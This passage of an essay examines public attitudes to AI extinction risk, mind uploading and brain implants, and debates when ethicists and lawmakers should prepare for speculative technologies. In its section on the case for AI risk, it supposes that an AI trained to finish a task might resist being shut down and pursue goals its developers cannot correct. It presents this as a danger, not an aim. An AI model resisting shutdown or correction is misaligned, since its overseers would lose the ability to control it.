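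Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) on 2,507 people, including members of the British and American public and British students. Of the 183 Americans they began with, almost 80% thought human extinction would be bad, and participants strongly agreed that people have a moral duty to prevent it, according to the British Psychological Society. The researchers then gave 1,251 members of the British public one of five versions of Parfit's comparison.

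As Parfit believed, most people thought extinction was terrible but didn't regard it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. More people saw it as uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, or described a utopian future that extinction would prevent. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mainly think about the immediate death and suffering.

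This kind of distance doesn't depend on when the catastrophe happens. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2030 may still give no thought to the people who would have lived in 2300. Ignoring those people needn't make anyone complacent, since eight billion deaths are reason enough to worry. It matters more when people have to choose between reducing the risk of extinction and reducing the risk of a smaller disaster, such as a severe pandemic, because someone who ignores later generations would see much less difference between the two.

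### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of AI companies sometimes fear the opposite problem, that dramatic talk of extinction makes people forget the harm AI does today. For example, the essayist in The Conversation accused billionaires of distracting people with a grand future, and Ng complained that hype about evil AI concealed job losses.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with 10,800 participants. Some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People in every group worried more about these present harms than about extinction. Hoes told the University of Zurich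 that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, welcomes the result and argues that claims of distraction are generally false. Its author notes that Hoes called extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so any bias she had would have been against the people her finding helped.

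The result is strong evidence about what people feel soon after reading a headline. But the distraction argument is also about limited newspaper space and parliamentary time, which the result doesn't cover. A minister might spend a year on superintelligence and neglect biased software even if voters remained worried about both.

The participants' greater concern about present harms may not be an effect of distance, because present harms are also more certain and easier to picture. Similarly, in the Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk to many jobs, against 33% for extinction. They were judging how likely each outcome was, so they may simply have thought extinction less likely.

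Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also found extinction a weak theme when they tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents for their study *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to get people to act. The researchers, who work for organisations that want to influence public opinion or policy on AI, recommend campaigning on everyday concerns.

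One proposed explanation for the weakness of extinction messages is that people avoid thinking about their own death. Another is that they find nothing in their own lives to connect with the end of humanity. Neither explanation depends much on when extinction would happen, so people would resist a warning about extinction next year just as much.

Another of their explanations, exponential growth bias, does involve time. People tend to expect steady growth even when something is doubling. If an AI ability doubles every four months, it will be 8 times as great after one year and 64 times after two. Someone who saw the first doubling and expected the same increase every four months would predict only 4 times and 7 times. That mistake would make powerful AI seem further off than it is. But the AIMS respondents guessed two and five years, which suggests that people don't expect a long wait, even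 if they misjudge growth.

### From uploads to AI risk

People who have already decided that mind uploading or human–machine hybrids are fantasy may also dismiss warnings about AI. When the same person promises digital immortality and warns that AI could kill everyone, a listener who finds the promise ridiculous may stop trusting the speaker and ignore the warning too. Or the listener may dismiss both as science fiction without thinking about who made the claims.

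Ng's remarks in 2017 suggest a third way this could happen. He moved from doubting that AI could become sentient to dismissing "evil AI killer robots". Someone who thinks a machine must be conscious to be dangerous could doubt AI risk because they doubt that consciousness can be simulated.

The 2023 AIMS survey is one of the few sources that cover AI risk, uploading and science fiction together. Some of its results fit the idea that doubts about one subject spill over to another. People who agreed that "reality matches science fiction" tended to see more risk from AI than people who disagreed. But the relationship was weak, and those who agreed also trusted AI more and felt more positive about it. They might have answered this way simply because they find AI impressive, without any spill-over of doubt.

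Pauketat and colleagues combined support for three global bans, on sentient AI, "AI-enhanced humans" and "robot-human hybrids", into a single score. People with higher scores also saw a greater risk of extinction. People who want to ban hybrids presumably don't think of them as pure fantasy, so those who take merger seriously may also take AI risk seriously. But a general dislike of new technology would produce the same pattern, and some of the correlation may come from support for banning sentient AI rather than from views about merger.

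The survey's questions about uploading don't help much. Respondents generally opposed it, but in one question they read that people "could upload their minds into computers" in the future and then said whether this would be good. Their answers measure approval, so a person who thinks uploading will never work could still rate it highly.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe did not reduce concern about bias and job losses. That is a reason to doubt that ridicule spreads easily from one AI risk to others, since concern should have fallen if people found warnings of extinction so silly that they stopped listening to anything about AI. Uploading may be a harder case, because most people have never encountered it outside fiction, while bias and job losses are familiar from the news.

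A direct test of the spill-over would have to hold the AI warning constant and change what surrounds it. Everyone would read the same short article about AI systems escaping human control, followed by one of these:

- a prediction by the same author that people will upload their minds
- the same prediction by a different author
- a passage of equal length, by the original author, on something ordinary such as better weather forecasts

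Participants would then estimate the chance that AI will cause lasting, civilisation-wide harm, say when they expect it, and rate their concern and their support for regulation. Researchers would also need to ask how plausible each person finds uploading, and should do so in a separate survey some weeks earlier. Asking on the day would make everybody think about uploading alongside AI risk, including the group that reads about the weather.

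If only the first group took the warning less seriously, the author's lost credibility would be the likely cause. If both groups that read about uploading did so, the subject itself would be contaminating the warning. In either case the effect should be largest among people who had called uploading impossible. Since it would probably be small, the experiment would need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1, each group would need

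n ≈ 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 1,570 people

or about 4,700 in all, fewer than half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

Researchers could also run a cheaper version of this test in the AIMS survey. Every respondent first read a definition of "robots/AIs" that gave "virtual copies of human brains" as an example, and nearly half of those with an opinion later agreed that AI was likely to cause extinction. Nobody knows whether the share would have been higher without those five words. In a future survey, the researchers could leave them out for half of the respondents and compare the answers.

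## Is it reasonable to set these futures aside for now?

Even if the feeling that a future is remote has little effect on how people judge AI risk, it might sensibly guide how they spend their time. Ethicists and lawmakers can't study everything, and those who want to leave uploading and human enhancement for later have better reasons than a gut feeling. Some of their reasons go back to an argument about nanotechnology.

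### When the "if" drops out

In the 2000s some ethicists expected nanotechnology to bring brain interfaces and extremely long lives, and were already debating who should have access to them. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objected that people began such debates with "if this technology arrives", then dropped the "if" and presented a problem that needed attention today. For example, if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. But it doesn't follow that anyone who doubts the research now is complicit in murder, since the treatment doesn't exist and may never work.

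Nordmann found the same step in the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces. Paralysed patients had gone from sending 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or roughly five letters, a minute about four years later. According to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. They didn't, and even the speech implant that Card and colleagues tested is still well short of natural speech. But Nordmann's own scepticism has proved only partly right. He saw no way to get from controlling a device by concentrating to communicating thoughts at close to the speed of speech, because nobody knew how to find a thought's meaning in the brain. Engineers got round that problem by decoding attempted mouth movements.

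His main complaint was about wasted ethical concern, which he called a scarce resource. He wanted ethicists to direct it to deep brain stimulation, which patients were already living with. In this treatment, implanted electrodes treat tremor or severe depression and can change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. Seven years later, Schick (2014), in *Lessons for the Future?*, still found that few of the enhancement technologies under debate had advanced far enough to raise the questions bioethicists were discussing.

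Another philosopher, Rebecca Roache, answered Nordmann in 2008. She argued that avoiding speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She considered speculation a side issue and held that people should put their effort where it does the most good, which can include preparing for an unlikely outcome if it would be terrible enough. Nordmann could accept all that and still reply that ethicists misjudge where they do the most good when they mistake remote possibilities for likely ones.

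Nordmann's argument is weaker on who decides what is incredible. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that picturing 2050 without human-level AI required a big assumption, so the possibility of having it by then deserved consideration. Nordmann compared this to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. He was right that failing to rule something out doesn't make it likely. But by 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. Ethicists who had taken Nordmann's advice would have lost almost two decades of thinking about it.

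Much of this dispute is about how scenarios should be used. In an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, an ethicist proposes that the more of a technology's features someone has to guess, the more they should stick to theory. Grunwald, who works on the ethics of nanotechnology, also allows speculation but says it isn't applied ethics. On this view, philosophers can learn something about identity from a story about a duplicated person, but a parliament can't use it to decide what to put in a law on uploading.

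Nordmann accepts thought experiments too, provided nobody treats them as forecasts. He thinks critics should question any vision that people now use to justify research. By that test, Merge Labs deserves scrutiny today, because investors already fund its research.

### Who gains from the visions?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask who benefits from describing these futures. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. They argue, in a case summarised on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, that the drive to build AGI has its roots in the 20th-century eugenics movement, and that the people building AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for systems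 that harm marginalised groups.

Gebru and her co-authors had already made the charge of distraction in a statement that DAIR (2023) published after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They linked the letter's organisers to a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans" and "trillions of digital people", and complained that the letter ignored exploited workers, stolen data and the growing power of a few companies. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who had written an earlier paper with Gebru, similarly said the letter's priorities benefited the supporters of the organisation behind it.

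A promoter's motive can't show that a claim is false. Altman's stake in Merge Labs doesn't affect whether ultrasound can read neurons. Hoes and Gilardi also found no sign that headlines about catastrophe distracted the people who read them.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Plenty of people worry about AI without wanting to be enhanced or to settle other planets, so criticizing uploading as a billionaire's fantasy doesn't address their reasons for worrying.

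Even someone who accepts the whole charge has a reason to discuss these futures. If companies use grand visions to raise money and influence regulation, critics who ignore those visions let the companies present them unopposed. Gebru and Torres presumably agree, since they have written about these visions at length.

### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI as something like a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite how much those technologies changed the world. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it and from the spread of those products. A better AI model is an invention, and there is a big gap between that and a product people find useful.

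This distinction fits implants even better than it fits AI. In 2004 surgeons put a Utah array into a paralysed man, who learned to move a cursor with it. More than twenty years later, American regulators still haven't approved an implant of this kind for long-term use at home. If healthy people ever adopt brain implants, lawmakers will probably have advance warning.

Slow adoption gives a society time to write rules as problems appear, but it doesn't protect the first conscious emulation, which could suffer in a laboratory before any emulations were sold.

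Critics also doubt that AI will remain a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the job market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But in the LessWrong version, the same writer argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so has a company to promote, argues that nobody can treat AI as normal if it advances as much as he expects. How far AI advances matters a great deal here, because AI able to run most of a neuroscience laboratory would also shorten the wait for emulation.

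Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They still want policymakers to act, by making society more resilient. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell notes that their case against drastic measures doesn't extend to laws on the harms AI already causes.

### Rules before anyone depends on the technology

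In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in which people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it and change has become difficult. In 1900, for example, a government could have planned its cities differently for cars, but few people foresaw the traffic or the smog. By the time these problems were obvious, millions of homes stood where only a car could conveniently reach them.

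People often cite Collingridge in favour of early regulation, but half of his dilemma counts against it, because a technology's effects are hard to predict early on. A parliament that legislated for uploads now would have to guess whether the process destroys the brain, what an emulation costs to run and who owns the computer. Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so he recommended choices that are easy to reverse.

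Brain implants show why reversibility matters. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that Second Sight, an American company, had stopped supporting its artificial retinas after more than 350 people had received them. Some recipients were left with obsolete hardware in their eyes and nobody to repair it. Requiring a company to fund long-term support, or to publish its designs if it closes, is much easier before it has customers.

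Waiting doesn't always end badly. The first baby conceived by IVF was born in Britain in 1978, and Parliament passed a law governing the technique in 1990. The law was arguably twelve years late, but by then lawmakers knew what clinics did.

### Subtracting the time needed to prepare

Suppose a country needs 20 years to agree on laws for emulated people. That is longer than Britain took over IVF, but an emulation would raise harder questions, including whether it can own property or refuse to be copied. The latest safe time to start is then

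latest start = arrival date − time needed to prepare

Subtracting 20 years from the neuroscientists' median date of 2125 gives 2105, so on the median alone the matter could wait nearly eight decades. But in the same survey, the estimated chance of a human emulation by 2075 was 10%, and subtracting 20 years from that date gives 2055. Other forecasts leave less time, or none.

| Forecast | Date | Latest start with 20 years' preparation |
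|---|---|---|
| Human emulation, neuroscientists' median | 2125 | 2105 |
| Human emulation, neuroscientists' 10% date | 2075 | 2055 |
| Generic human emulation, Schons | late 2040s | late 2020s |
| Human emulation soon after an early AGI | early 2030s | early 2010s |
| A conscious computer, Caviola and Saad's 50% date | 2050 | 2030 |
| A conscious computer, Caviola and Saad's 20% date | 2030 | 2010 |

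On the neuroscientists' figures, a country that starts in 2055 has a 10% chance of being caught without a law, and one that starts in 2105 has a 50% chance. If being caught out would do harm worth 100 units, the 50-year delay costs 40 units on average:

(50% − 10%) × 100 = 40

The delay is worthwhile only if 50 years of saved effort and better knowledge are worth more than that. The answer also depends on the assumption that preparation takes 20 years. If it required an international treaty that took 50 years to negotiate, preparation would have had to start by 2025 to finish by the 10% date.

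If progress is slow, lawmakers could reasonably wait to act until someone emulates a mouse brain. Someone will almost certainly emulate a mouse before a human, and the survey's medians for the two are 60 years apart, which would leave time to prepare. But in the LessWrong memo's schedule for emulation after AGI, scanning a human brain takes only two to four months once the mouse is finished, which would leave a parliament too little time to pass a law.

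### Small chances and enormous stakes

Longtermists have another reason not to wait, which is that even a tiny chance matters if enough is at stake. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save, on average,

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives

This kind of sum can justify almost anything. If the end is paradise, Torres asks, "what exactly is off the table"? Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a huge number of lives in return. However unlikely you think that is, the stranger can keep raising the number, without offering any new evidence, until the sum favors handing over the wallet.

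Brennan answers that longtermist philosophers generally regard this as an unwelcome paradox and often try to resolve it. One option is to ignore chances below some threshold, but any threshold seems arbitrary. Another is to refuse certain acts regardless of how the calculation comes out, on the grounds that a person who thinks an atrocity would save the world is far more likely to be mistaken than right.

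Brennan also points out that people who worry about AI mostly expect it well before 2100 and don't think they are betting on one chance in a billion. A 10% chance of emulation by 2075 isn't tiny either. It is about as likely as rolling a total of five with two dice, so taking it seriously doesn't require Pascal's mugging. The probabilities become tiny when people estimate how much difference one project would make, as in the memo's estimate of three in a million for funding emulation research. An estimate that small could easily have the wrong sign, since the same research might also speed up dangerous AI.

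### What the case for AI risk needs

Altman wrote about merging with machines and helped found a company to attempt it. He also signed the 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (quoted in Goudarzi, 2023). Some people support both causes, but the statement doesn't mention merger or machine consciousness, and the main argument for it doesn't depend on either.

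That argument has three premises: developers build AI systems that outdo people at tasks such as planning, persuasion and hacking; some of these systems pursue goals that their developers chose badly or can't correct; and companies and governments deploy them so widely that nobody can easily switch them off. If all three hold, the systems could do lasting harm across a whole civilisation.

A system doesn't have to feel anything to resist being shut down. A chess program will defend its king without fearing checkmate. Similarly, an AI trained to finish a task might act to prevent a shutdown simply because it can't finish once it is off. So even if Ng is right to doubt that AI will become sentient, that doesn't weaken the argument.

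All three premises could still be true if Seth is right that only living things can be conscious, and if nobody ever emulates even a worm. Someone who rejects the argument has to dispute one of the premises, as Narayanan and Kapoor do when they predict that AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies.

Some estimates of what would be lost through extinction do include digital people. Bostrom's higher figure in the 2013 paper was 10⁵² lives, which counts emulated people throughout the reachable universe. A reader who thinks emulations would be unconscious has reason to reject that figure, but the eight billion people already alive would still be at risk.

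### Dangers that need a digital mind or a merger

Mistreatment of digital minds is a danger only if computers can have experiences. If they can, a company could mistreat thousands of copies of one emulated worker by resetting them every evening and deleting any that complained. The earliest emulations may be in the most danger, because they will probably contain mistakes and nobody will know how those mistakes feel to the emulation.

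People can also make the opposite mistake and attribute feelings to programs that have none. The DAIR statement by Gebru and her co-authors warned that talk of digital minds makes people see a sentient being behind a chatbot's text and hold the software responsible instead of the company that built it. Protecting programs that feel nothing could give companies an excuse to avoid that responsibility.

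If the bodily account of identity is right, a clinic that offers destructive uploads would be killing its customers while using their satisfied copies to advertise the procedure. Implants raise more familiar worries. An implant that writes to the brain could change what its user wants, and the essayist in The Conversation expects transhumanism to greatly increase inequality if it develops under conditions like today's.

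### Brain data

Some of these concerns are already a matter for lawmakers. Nordmann's list of if-and-then arguments included the fear that brain interfaces would invade people's privacy by letting machines read minds. Machines still can't read minds in that sense, but a device can collect private information without decoding thoughts. Recordings of brain activity can reveal epilepsy or how well someone sleeps, and anyone can buy a headset that makes such recordings. Neuralink already trains software on its participants' recordings.

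Chile acted first, amending its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a politician who had championed the change, later bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and sued the company over its use of his data. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data. Emotiv had argued that it used anonymised data for research, but the court required specific consent for that. Some lawyers think ordinary privacy law could have produced the same result without new "neurorights". They may be right, but the amendment at least removed any doubt that brain data was covered.

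UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-medical use on children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor staff productivity. It also calls for explicit consent and transparency. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on what each country does with it.

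These rules are close to what Collingridge had in mind. Few people use the devices yet, a government can revise a consent requirement when it learns more, and the protection is worth having even if nobody ever merges with a machine. No similar rules exist for digital minds. Existing law probably wouldn't cover an emulated mouse, since privacy rules protect people and the rules on animal experiments protect living animals.
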